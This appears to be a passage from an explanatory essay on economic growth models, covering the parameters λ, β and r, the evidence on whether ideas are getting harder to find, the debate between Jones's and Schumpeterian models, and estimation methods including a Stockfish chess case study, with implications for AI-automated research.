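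Identical copies may also think of the same ideas. If a thousand copies consider the same twenty approaches promising, most will repeat each other's work unless somebody directs them elsewhere. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews research on a related problem among human scientists who use AI tools. It cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 by Hao and colleagues (2026), which found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%.

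A narrower range of topics makes duplication more likely but does not prove it, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Some evidence also points in the other direction. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hill and Stein (2026), who examined research after the introduction of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. They found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. Both studies concern people who use AI as a tool, so they offer only indirect evidence about λ for AI systems that do research themselves.

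### More copies or faster ones

AI systems can also increase research effort by working faster, which affects progress differently from adding researchers. If every researcher works ten times as fast and experiments keep pace, the field completes ten years of work in one. The rate of progress rises tenfold whatever the value of λ, because no additional people work in parallel. Having ten times as many researchers raises it by a factor of only 10^λ. For n copies that each work s times as fast as a human researcher, the rate of progress is proportional to s · n^λ.

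The table compares three ways to get 100 times the work of one human researcher. It assumes that one copy at ten times the speed costs as much to run as ten copies at normal speed, which may not be true.

| Number of copies | Speed of each copy | Rate of progress, λ = 0.75 | Rate of progress, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 56 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a system works ten times as fast as one researcher, a forecaster who counts it as ten researchers and then applies λ to the total will underestimate its effect whenever λ is below 1.

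Slow experiments reduce the gain from thinking faster. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for results that cannot be sped up, thinking ten times as fast lets them finish only 1.8 times as quickly. Extra copies could start other projects during the wait if they have the equipment or computing power to run more experiments.

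## Do new ideas get harder to find as a field advances?

The parameter β determines how quickly the boost from extra researchers fades. With research effort fixed, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 13% if β is 0.2 and by 91% if β is 3.4. Economists have estimated both values from data, 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the American economy as a whole.

### Why research might get harder or easier

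Past discoveries can make research harder by using up the easy finds, and also by adding to what later researchers have to know. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) found in 2009 that inventors were first patenting at older ages and that research teams had grown. He argued that people now have to learn more before they can advance their field. Someone who finishes training at 30 instead of 25 and works until 65 has a research career of 35 years instead of 40.

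Past discoveries can also make research easier, partly because researchers can combine new techniques with old ones. Ten techniques form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If enough of the new pairs are useful and easy to find, a fixed staff could achieve faster and faster percentage growth, which corresponds to a negative β. This can't last forever, because with a negative β the formula for cumulative research implies that a fixed staff would make A infinite within a finite time.

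In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws, each of which counts only if it beats the best result so far. Suppose a field tests designs of random quality. The hundredth design has a 1% chance of being the best yet, and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. On average, the field sets 2.3 new records between the hundredth and thousandth tests, and it needs another 9,000 tests to set 2.3 more. A steady flow of improvements therefore requires exponentially growing research, even if researchers don't become less capable.

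The size of each improvement depends on how rare very good designs are. In the most convenient case, design quality follows a Pareto distribution, so the share of designs better than A is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 2, designs that are twice as good are four times as rare. Under a Pareto distribution, the average percentage gain from a successful draw stays the same as the field advances, while the chance of success falls in proportion to A^(−β). With E draws a year, the growth rate of A is proportional to E · A^(−β), which is the idea production function with λ equal to 1. In this model, β measures how quickly better ideas become scarce. If excellent designs are rarer than a Pareto distribution implies, as they are with a bell curve, β rises as the field advances.

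### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with research effort in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of A / E

In Romer's model this ratio is constant. In Jones's model, with λ equal to 1, it equals θ · A^(−β) and falls as A rises. One can therefore calculate β from two growth rates:

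β = rate at which research productivity falls / growth rate of A

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because they expected less duplication when research grows gradually over decades than when it doubles within a year. The choice hardly affects r, because a lower λ would also lower β.

Most of their data on research effort are in dollars, which pay for equipment and materials as well as people. They divided this spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of graduates it could hire. If a laboratory's budget quadruples while graduate pay doubles, its research effort has doubled. Without this adjustment, research productivity would appear to fall even in Romer's model, because wages rise as the economy grows. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave similar results.

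Like Kortum's model, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises productivity, A, by a constant percentage. The paper notes that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with this definition and were a key motivation for Kortum's model. It acknowledges that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

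### Results by field

The table shows their estimates of β and r, which equals 1/β because λ is 1. For each crop, the first figure is based only on seed research, and the second also includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

| Field and measure of progress | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
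| Soybean yields | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.40 / none |
| Firms, sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Firms, market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Firms, sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| American economy, total factor productivity | −5.1% | 3.4 | 0.29 |

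Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treated this growth rate, about 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level. The 2020 version of the paper has the same 18-fold figure.

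The 18-fold rise in research effort depends on which research is included. Bloom and colleagues collected the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers. Many of these firms also do unrelated research, so one version of the calculation weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. With these weights, effort rose 8-fold and r is about 7. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise and an r of 4.6. If Intel had done all the relevant research, effort would have risen 347-fold and r would be 2.6, but Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

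Agricultural research has a much lower r than chip research. Bui (2025), in slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reports that research on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Cotton has the only negative β in the table, and it is no longer negative when only seed research is counted. With crop protection included, cotton research rose 1.7-fold in forty years, so the estimate is based on a small change in effort.

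For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life saved by lower death rates from cancer and heart disease, and research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. They did not calculate β because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. When they used clinical trials to measure effort, research productivity fell by 10.1% a year for breast cancer and 7.2% for heart disease. But in cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later.

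The firm-level data cover publicly traded American companies that report research spending. Among the 469 firms with three decades of data, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Productivity fell in more than 85% of all firms in the data. The β for these firms is lower than for the whole economy, partly because the main sample includes only decades in which a firm grew. An annual productivity decline of 11.1% and a β of 1.1 imply that sales grew by about 10% a year, far faster than the economy. Firms can also grow for reasons unrelated to research, which makes these values of r less reliable than those for chips and crops.

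For the whole economy, the measure of research effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which includes films, books and music as well as research and software. Since the 1930s, this effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady. The resulting β of 3.4 is close to the 3.1 that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite.

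### Why chips have a high r

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet r is about 17 times as high for chips. This is possible because the yearly decline depends on how quickly A grows as well as on how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only 13%. Total factor productivity has doubled only about one and a half times since the 1930s, but a doubling reduces research productivity by 91%.

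Growth rates lead to the same conclusion. Research effort on chips grew by 6.8% a year and the number of transistors by 35%, so the transistor count doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Bloom and colleagues think that research on chips grew so fast because information technology is useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips made the investment worthwhile even as each researcher's contribution to the growth rate shrank.

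Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, objects to the word "harder". Transistor density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase. The draft estimated that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first, but it also added 32 million times as much density, so productivity measured in transistors added per researcher had risen enormously. This is compatible with a β of 0.2, at which the amount each researcher adds to A grows with A, but not quite in proportion to it.

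The contrast between chips and the economy also depends partly on units. If we measured progress by how useful chips are, and usefulness grew with the square root of the transistor count, r would be 2.5 instead of 5, still much higher than the economy's 0.29.

### Could measurement errors explain the decline?

Economists may underestimate progress, for example because official statistics miss improvements in the quality of goods, but a constant error would not change the result. If research productivity had stayed the same since the 1930s, a 23-fold rise in effort would have turned growth of 1.5% a year into almost 35%. According to Bui's summary of the paper's reply, research effort doubled every 10 to 15 years in most of the cases studied, so the true growth rate would also have had to double that often for research productivity to stay constant.

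Errors in measuring research effort are more serious, because any research that early statistics missed makes later growth look too large. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including older chip companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The choice of wages matters too, but according to Bui, a dataset on American manufacturing firms let the team count scientists directly. By that count, research productivity still fell by 6% a year.

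Chip companies also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues reply that this help would raise measured research productivity, so it cannot explain the decline. These discoveries can still distort β. Suppose they made chip researchers 3% more productive every year. Ideas within the field would then have to get harder to find by 9.8% a year to produce the observed decline of 6.8%. This would put β at 0.28 and r at 3.6, so less of the progress would be due to the chip industry's own research.

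Research can also become less productive because of how people organise it, even if good ideas remain plentiful. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* argues that we may have become worse at finding ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention the possibility that established firms have shifted towards "defensive" research to protect their market position. Such a shift would lower θ, which their calculation treats as constant. If θ had fallen by 2% a year since the 1930s, the economy's β would be about 2.1 instead of 3.4, and r would be 0.48. A steady decline in θ is hard to distinguish from fishing out, because both reduce research productivity over time.

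Falling average ability among researchers has a similar effect. When Ekerdt and Wu correct for it, the model's predicted long-run growth rate, and therefore r, becomes 1.85 times as high. In Jones's version of the model, this adds 0.5 percentage points to growth. If the same factor applied to the 0.29 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, r would be about 0.54. In a newer version with data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the decline in research productivity is half as large as earlier studies reported, so ideas still get harder to find.

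One objection to using national data is that researchers may be spread over a growing number of products, so research per product hardly rises. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied chips and crops separately, and found that research productivity fell there too.

### Fewer ideas or less growth?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. It separates two steps that Bloom and colleagues' firm-level study combines, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Using patents to measure ideas, it finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input has risen. The percentage increase in patents from 1% more research has stayed flat or risen.

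They also find that firms whose patents grow faster tend to have faster growth in output per worker, and that this relationship has been fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined, so growth may have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

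This evidence conflicts with Kortum's model, in which patents per researcher fall as a field advances. Companies may have started to patent smaller improvements, which would raise the count without making research more productive. But the 2025 version of the same paper, which follows American firms' patenting over 46 years, finds little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents either. The steady link between patents and growth also makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since well-run firms may both patent more and grow faster.

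If Fort and colleagues are right, the estimates of β from firms' sales are too high, because they attribute all of the slowdown in growth to harder ideas. The estimate for the whole economy could be too high for the same reason. This objection applies less to the results for chips and crops, because transistor counts and yields measure technical progress directly. Those fields clearly needed more research to keep progressing at the same percentage rate.

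### What carries over to AI research

The values of r in the table range from 0.14 for corn to about 5 for chips, so an average across fields would be a poor guide to AI. Still, β is probably positive in AI too, because the one negative estimate is fragile and even the fast-moving chip industry needed a growing research effort.

The chip industry is probably the closest comparison to AI. In both fields, technical progress is directly measurable and has been extremely fast. Both records cover many doublings, whereas the estimate for the whole economy comes from fewer than two. The chip industry's r of 5 does not apply to AI because the units differ, but the comparison suggests that research productivity can fall rapidly even when r is high.

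AI research is also much younger than corn breeding. Bui notes that Bloom and colleagues studied established technologies and might have missed emerging fields, including AI, in which research productivity is still rising. If AI follows the same pattern as cancer research, estimates of β from its early years would be lower than its later value.

Some reasons for a positive β apply less to AI systems than to people. Each new human researcher has to spend years learning what others already know, while a company can copy a trained AI system without training each copy from scratch. Better researchers might also choose more promising ideas to test. But if AI systems choose from the same pool of ideas as people, they will also use up the easiest ones first. In Kortum's model, more draws raise the rate of progress for a while, but each new record is harder to beat than the last.

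The effect of faster AI research on economic growth depends partly on what is holding growth back. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if falling research productivity is the main constraint, as Bloom and colleagues' results suggest, adding many AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right that the problem lies elsewhere, the same researchers could make algorithms improve much faster but raise economic growth by less.

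## Can growth be explained without ideas getting harder to find?

A growing number of researchers and a steady growth rate do not prove that β is above zero, because the extra researchers might be spread over a growing number of products, with no more researchers working on each product than before. Schumpeterian growth theory offers this explanation. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others developed it in the 1990s, after Jones had shown that Romer's model did not fit the data.

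### Researchers per product line

Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers and 100 product lines, so ten researchers work on improving each line. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers, but the larger market also has room for 200 product lines. Each line still has ten researchers, and its productivity grows as fast as before. People gain from more products to choose from, but growth does not speed up.

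If Q is the number of product lines, the two models are

Jones: growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

Schumpeterian: growth rate of A = θ · (E/Q)^λ

In the second equation, A is the average productivity of a product line. It does not appear on the right-hand side, so a constant number of researchers per line produces constant percentage growth, as in Romer's model. If Q grows in proportion to the population, E/Q depends only on the share of people who do research.

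Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, point out that this theory still allows technology to become more complex. Each improvement costs more as A rises, but a more productive economy also has more to spend on research. Growth can then stay constant if research spending stays a constant share of GDP.

The models differ most in their long-run predictions:

| Change | Jones's model | Schumpeterian model |
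|---|---|---|
| Population and number of researchers double | A temporary rise in growth | No change in the growth of A once product lines have doubled |
| Share of people in research doubles | A temporary rise in growth | A permanent rise in growth, by a factor of 2^λ |
| Population stops growing | Growth fades towards zero | A keeps growing at the same rate |

### Ha and Howitt's tests

Ha and Howitt compared the models using American productivity from 1950 to 2000. They used three measures of research effort: the number of scientists and engineers in the United States, the number in five rich countries combined, and American research spending adjusted for productivity.

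Their first test compares trends. Productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year and had no significant trend. The number of researchers in the five countries grew by an average of 4.7% a year, but this growth rate fell by about 0.14 percentage points each year. In Jones's model, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, perhaps after an initial rise. Instead, it fell until about 1975 and then rose. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of American GDP from 1957 to 2000, as the Schumpeterian model requires.

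Headcounts fit that model less well. The trend line for American researchers per worker roughly doubled over the fifty years. If λ were 1, growth should have doubled too, but if λ were 0.2, it should have risen by only 15%, which would be easy to miss in such variable data.

The second test uses the logarithmic form of Jones's equation, ln g_A = ln θ + λ · ln E − β · ln A. If growth is steady, λ · ln E − β · ln A must be steady too, even though E and A both rise. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. Ha and Howitt found no such relationship between productivity and any of their three measures of research effort, though they acknowledge that failing to detect one does not prove that none exists. The Schumpeterian model requires E/Q to keep returning to the same level, and all seven of Ha and Howitt's measures of E/Q passed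 this test.

In the third test, they fitted both models to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. Jones's model had the larger error in eleven of twelve comparisons, and its average error was almost twice as large, because it predicted a slowdown while growth was rising. But the forecasts end during the productivity acceleration of the 1990s, which favours the more optimistic model. Over the full period, neither model fits much better than a straight line.

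The results also depend on whether defence and space research is included. Without it, the growth in the number of researchers no longer has a significant downward trend, which helps Jones's model, and research spending rises as a share of GDP, which counts against the Schumpeterian one. The forecasts still favour the Schumpeterian model, but its measures based on headcount no longer pass the second test. Ha and Howitt object to leaving this research out because it made up more than half the total in some years and helped create the modern computer and aircraft industries.

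### Herzer's review and new evidence

In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer (2020) reviewed 17 studies that tested the two theories against each other. Nine favoured the Schumpeterian model and only one favoured Jones's. Three supported a hybrid in which product lines grow more slowly than the population. Three fitted none of these models, and one counted against Jones's model without establishing the alternative.

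Herzer argues that flaws in the data and methods could explain much of this apparent support for the Schumpeterian model. Some studies filled long gaps in the number of researchers by interpolating between known values. Ha and Howitt, for example, used Jones's own estimates for the four other countries before 1965, which assume that the ratio of these countries' researchers to American researchers was the same in 1950 as in 1965. If the true numbers drifted away from such estimates, a test could miss a real relationship between research and productivity.

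Studies based on spending may adjust inaccurately for rising pay and prices because no long-run price index exists for research.

Other studies regress productivity growth on the growth of research effort, but in Jones's model, growth also depends on how far A is from the level that current effort can sustain. Leaving out this gap can make research effort look unimportant. Herzer also warns that common statistical tests can make a drifting research share look stable if they include too few past values.

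Patents are a poor substitute for productivity as a measure of ideas. Herzer calculates that the growth of the American patent stock between 1980 and 2014 implies growth in output per worker of 4.3% a year, but the actual rate was 1.6%.

Herzer ran his own tests on productivity and headcount data without interpolation, for the United States from 1981 to 2014 and for 19 other rich countries. The share of workers in research rose in every country, while productivity growth showed no lasting increase. The number of researchers was cointegrated with productivity but not with total employment. He concludes that the data support Jones's model and reject the Schumpeterian and hybrid models.

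Herzer's estimates of λ and β imply an r of about 0.38 for the United States and 0.17 for the other countries. The US value is close to the one third that Jones assumed and the 0.29 that Bloom and colleagues found. The estimates of λ itself, 0.13 and 0.01, are less reliable because the dependent variable in Herzer's equation is the growth rate, while Jones's model is linear in the logarithm of the growth rate. Both of Herzer's coefficients should therefore also contain the average growth rate as a factor, which cancels in r but distorts the estimates of λ and β.

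Herzer's result has limits too. The American test uses only 34 yearly observations, and when he measured research by deflated spending, the data supported neither theory. He also used employment in place of the number of product lines, but more researchers per worker does not necessarily mean more researchers per product.

The table shows how well each kind of evidence can distinguish between the theories, assuming employment or GDP is a good proxy for the number of product lines.

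| Finding | Jones's model | Schumpeterian model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth with a stable research share | Compatible | Compatible |
| Steady growth with a steadily rising research share | Compatible | Incompatible, unless λ is very low |
| Faster growth when the research share is higher | Compatible if the effect is temporary | Compatible |
| Steady growth while the growth of research effort falls | Compatible only if adjustment is slow | Compatible if the research share is stable |

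The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in chips and crops does not rule out the Schumpeterian explanation. Philippe Aghion and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room to improve. Research productivity would then fall for each product, but not necessarily for the economy as a whole.

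### The knife-edge argument

Jones's main theoretical objection is that the Schumpeterian model needs two parameters to have exact values. To see why, let κ (kappa) be the percentage rise in the number of product lines from a 1% larger population, and combine the two models:

growth rate of A = θ · (E/Q)^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose the population grows at a rate n and the research share stays constant. E then grows at the rate n and Q at the rate κ · n, so steady growth requires

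β · g_A = λ · (1 − κ) · n

If β is above zero and κ is below 1, long-run growth is r · (1 − κ) · n. This is Jones's result, except that population has a smaller effect. The research share determines long-run growth only if β is exactly 0 and κ is exactly 1, a requirement Jones calls a double knife-edge. Growth accelerates forever if β is 0 but κ is 0.9, and eventually fades if κ is 1 but β is slightly positive. Romer's model assumes a constant number of researchers, so it requires only that β be exactly 0.

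A near miss matters more when research effort grows faster. With κ at 0.9, β at 0, λ at 1 and population growth of 1% a year, the growth rate takes about 700 years to double, which would be hard to detect in fifty years of national data. With the same parameters, if the market and the research staff both doubled every year, the growth rate would double every ten years.

Defenders of the theory can give an economic reason for κ to be close to 1. If each product needs a certain number of customers to cover its development costs, a market twice as large can support twice as many products. Ha and Howitt also argue that exact assumptions make a theory simpler and easier to refute, whereas Jones's model can be made to fit awkward data by assuming a slow adjustment. Their estimates of κ in the combined model ranged from 1.1 to 2.25, above the range that Jones's version allows, but several were also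 well above the Schumpeterian value of 1.

Both mechanisms may also operate together. Cozzi (2023), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, shows that if growth would be zero without Jones's mechanism, Jones's formula determines any steady long-run rate, however the two mechanisms combine. If growth could continue without Jones's mechanism and the population grows slowly enough, the research share can determine the long-run rate. Research productivity falls in both cases, so the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured cannot distinguish them.

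### If fewer products would mean faster growth

Trammell raises a different problem in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If spreading researchers over many products holds growth back, concentrating them on fewer products should speed it up. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve each of 100 products by 2% a year. With λ equal to 1, concentrating them on ten products would improve each of those by 20% a year. After thirty years, those ten products would be about 220 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

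In most Schumpeterian models, large enough quantities of a few goods can make up for lost variety. Taken literally, nearly all of these models imply that an economy could produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products fast enough. Trammell finds this implausible, partly because any country or large firm could have tried a milder version. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in output.

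Young's original model avoids this result because extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. According to the 2026 paper, such severe diminishing returns are empirically questionable, so the growing number of products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

### What automation would do in each model

According to Trammell, AI forecasters have nearly always used Jones's approach. He thinks ideas getting harder to find explains most of the long decline in research productivity, but he worries that forecasters have relied too heavily on one school of thought.

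In a standard version of Jones's model, automating enough production and research makes growth hyperbolic, meaning it accelerates so quickly that output would become infinite at a finite date. The Schumpeterian approach allows both slower and faster outcomes.

If returns to research on each product diminish severely, there may be a maximum rate at which it can improve, however many automated researchers work on it. Robots could still build more robots, and better methods would let them do so faster and faster. If efficiency could improve by at most 2% a year, the rate at which robots multiply would take at least 35 years to double. The economic growth rate would rise without limit, but perhaps slowly.

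If returns do not diminish severely, human researchers have wasted enormous effort by spreading themselves over too many products. Automated researchers could then speed up growth greatly simply by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less likely than severely diminishing returns.

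The two schools agree that a shortage of labour is the main limit on output at any given time. They also agree that full automation would make growth accelerate, though they disagree about how fast.

### Product lines in AI research

An AI company can also hire more researchers without assigning more to core algorithms. Suppose its research staff grows from 100 to 1,600 in four years, but all the new researchers work on products such as coding assistants and voice systems. The original 100 keep improving the core algorithms, and A doubles every year.

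In this example, the core team never grew and its progress did not slow down, so β is zero for core algorithms and a hiring freeze would not affect their growth. A forecaster who uses total headcount would see four doublings of research effort and four doublings of A, and would infer that r is 1. If λ and β were both 1, growth should fall to about 22% of its old rate after a five-year hiring freeze.

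Jones's equation can fit this example if E includes only the people who contribute to A. In a field where A can be measured directly, the dispute is therefore partly about whom to count. Leaving out all product staff could also be a mistake, because a discovery made for a coding assistant may improve the core model too.

The Schumpeterian explanation also fits a single company less well than an economy. Separate entrepreneurs may each need their own product to earn a profit, but a company can move staff to core research. If it still assigns most new researchers to products, the reason may be that extra people on the core team would add little, or that the products earn more than faster algorithmic progress would.

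Companies' internal records of staff and computing power by project could help distinguish between the explanations. If the core team grew quickly while A improved at a steady rate, ideas probably got harder to find, unless the extra people mostly duplicated each other's work. If the core team hardly grew, the increase in total headcount provides little evidence about β.

A large transfer of staff from products to core research would be a stronger test. Both models predict faster progress at first. In Jones's model, the gain fades as the team uses up the easier ideas, while in the Schumpeterian model it lasts as long as the team keeps its new size. If β is near 1 and A doubles every year, much of the fading should be visible within two years.

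## How are the parameters estimated?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. In Bloom and colleagues' US data, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15% a year, which gives a ratio of 0.27. This calculation needs only two averages, and often no better data exist. But the ratio equals r only on a balanced growth path, and it can't be used to estimate λ and β separately.

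### When the growth ratio is wrong

The equation behind the long-run growth rate, in which ln g_A changes at the rate λ · g_E − β · g_A, also shows how the ratio can mislead. Dividing by β · g_E and rearranging gives

g_A / g_E = r − (rate of change of ln g_A) / (β · g_E)

On a balanced growth path, the last term is zero. When research effort is rising, the ratio is too low if growth in A is speeding up and too high if it is slowing down.

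Suppose λ and β both equal 1, so r is 1, and effort and A both double every year. If effort then starts to double every six months, A still doubles every year at first, so the ratio of A's growth rate to effort's falls to 0.5. If effort instead starts to double only every two years, the ratio jumps to 2. Averaging over a longer period brings the ratio closer to r, but slowly. Over the first five years after the slowdown, the average ratio is 1.35. If λ and β both equal 0.5, r is still 1, but the average is 1.53 because growth takes longer to adjust.

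Cunningham and colleagues use the growth ratio for AI because algorithmic progress has been fairly steady. They do not expect the method to keep working if AI systems start to accelerate research. The ratio would then underestimate r, provided that the measure of effort included the work done by AI systems.

### Why steady growth cannot separate λ from β

Suppose effort and A have both doubled every year for ten years, so each has risen 1,024-fold. If λ and β both equal 1, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 1,024 and the larger stock of ideas divides it by 1,024. If λ and β both equal 0.3, both factors are 8. The growth rate stays constant either way, so both pairs of values fit the data perfectly. Another ten years of steady growth would not help to choose between them.

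The two pairs predict different responses to a sudden change:

| Event | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate just after staff doubles overnight | 2 times the old rate | 1.23 times the old rate |
| Growth rate after a five-year hiring freeze | 22% of the old rate | 49% of the old rate |

Researchers can estimate λ from a sudden increase in staff, because A has not yet had time to change, and β from a period when staff is frozen, because effort stays constant while A keeps rising. A few abrupt changes in funding or staff can therefore be more informative than decades of smooth growth.

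Real data are never perfectly smooth, so they contain some information about each parameter. By a rule of thumb from Erdil and colleagues, the effective number of observations is the actual number times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of A and effort. In the American data ρ is 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations are equivalent to only about three for separating λ from β, although they can still provide a good estimate of r.

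If a company doubles a team because the team has just found a promising method, the faster progress that follows may be due to the method rather than the extra staff. Experiments avoid this problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising staff as well, but note that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers. Their answers would mostly describe the immediate effect, so they would help estimate λ rather than r.

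### Fitting the whole equation

Erdil and colleagues survey three methods that use the full history of effort and progress instead of two averages. Each method requires assumptions about noise, meaning the changes in A that the equation does not explain.

The first method, log-linear regression, adds an error term to the logarithmic form of the production function and finds the values of θ, λ and β that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because the error is added to a logarithm, it multiplies the growth rate. A field might grow 1.5 times as fast as expected in a good year and two thirds as fast in a bad one, but the model does not allow A to stay flat or fall, because a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. American total factor productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use this method for it. Measuring growth over longer intervals can avoid negative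 values, but effort then changes more within each interval, which makes the approximation less accurate.

Maximum likelihood, the second method, starts from the formula for cumulative research, in which A^β rises with the total research done. It adds a random term, so the same amount of research can produce different amounts of progress. A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. This method allows A to fall in a bad year.

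It also requires a detailed model of luck. Good and bad luck partly cancel out in a large field if each researcher's luck is independent, but not if everyone working at the same time shares the same luck. For the American economy and computer chess, Erdil and colleagues assumed that the variance of the random shocks rises in proportion to expected growth. If the shocks follow a bell curve, a fourfold rise in expected growth then doubles the size of a typical shock. They found that such choices substantially affect the estimates of λ, β and r, and that there is little theoretical guidance on which to make. If the model of luck is wrong, the estimates can be wrong even with plenty of data.

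The third method, Bayesian estimation, combines the same kind of model with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values seem plausible before looking at the data. It works even with fewer observations than parameters, but the prior then strongly influences the result. With plenty of data, the prior matters little and the estimates are close to those from maximum likelihood.

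Maximum likelihood estimates for the American economy were 1.33 for λ, 5.42 for β and 0.245 for r, and this value of r is close to the growth ratio. The standard errors of λ and β were large, at about 0.8 and 2.5. Erdil and colleagues also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the standard error of r was only 0.056.

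The data do not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The estimate of r is therefore precise only if we assume that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, drives productivity. The result is also weak evidence that λ is zero, because two series this closely correlated could easily obscure a real effect.

### The chess estimate

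Computer chess has much better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024 and measured how much each major round of changes improved its play in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into algorithmic efficiency using data on how much Stockfish improves with more computing time. A gain of about 99 Elo points corresponds to a doubling of A, meaning that the new version plays as well as the old one in half the time.

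Research effort was measured by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform where developers try out proposed changes to Stockfish. The resulting dataset has daily figures for effort and 255 observations of A.

The equation for Stockfish was fitted by maximum likelihood. The model allows for occasional large jumps because Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. If shocks followed a bell curve, this jump would have been almost impossible, and fitting it could have distorted the other estimates.

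| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

According to these estimates, doubling the number of tests immediately raises the rate of progress by 31%, and each doubling of A lowers it by 28%. The two effects can be estimated separately because effort and A were much less correlated here than in the American data.

The growth ratio would have greatly overestimated r here. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. If the fitted r is right, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The ratio would then be too high because Stockfish was improving much faster than its long-run rate, and its progress was slowing down.

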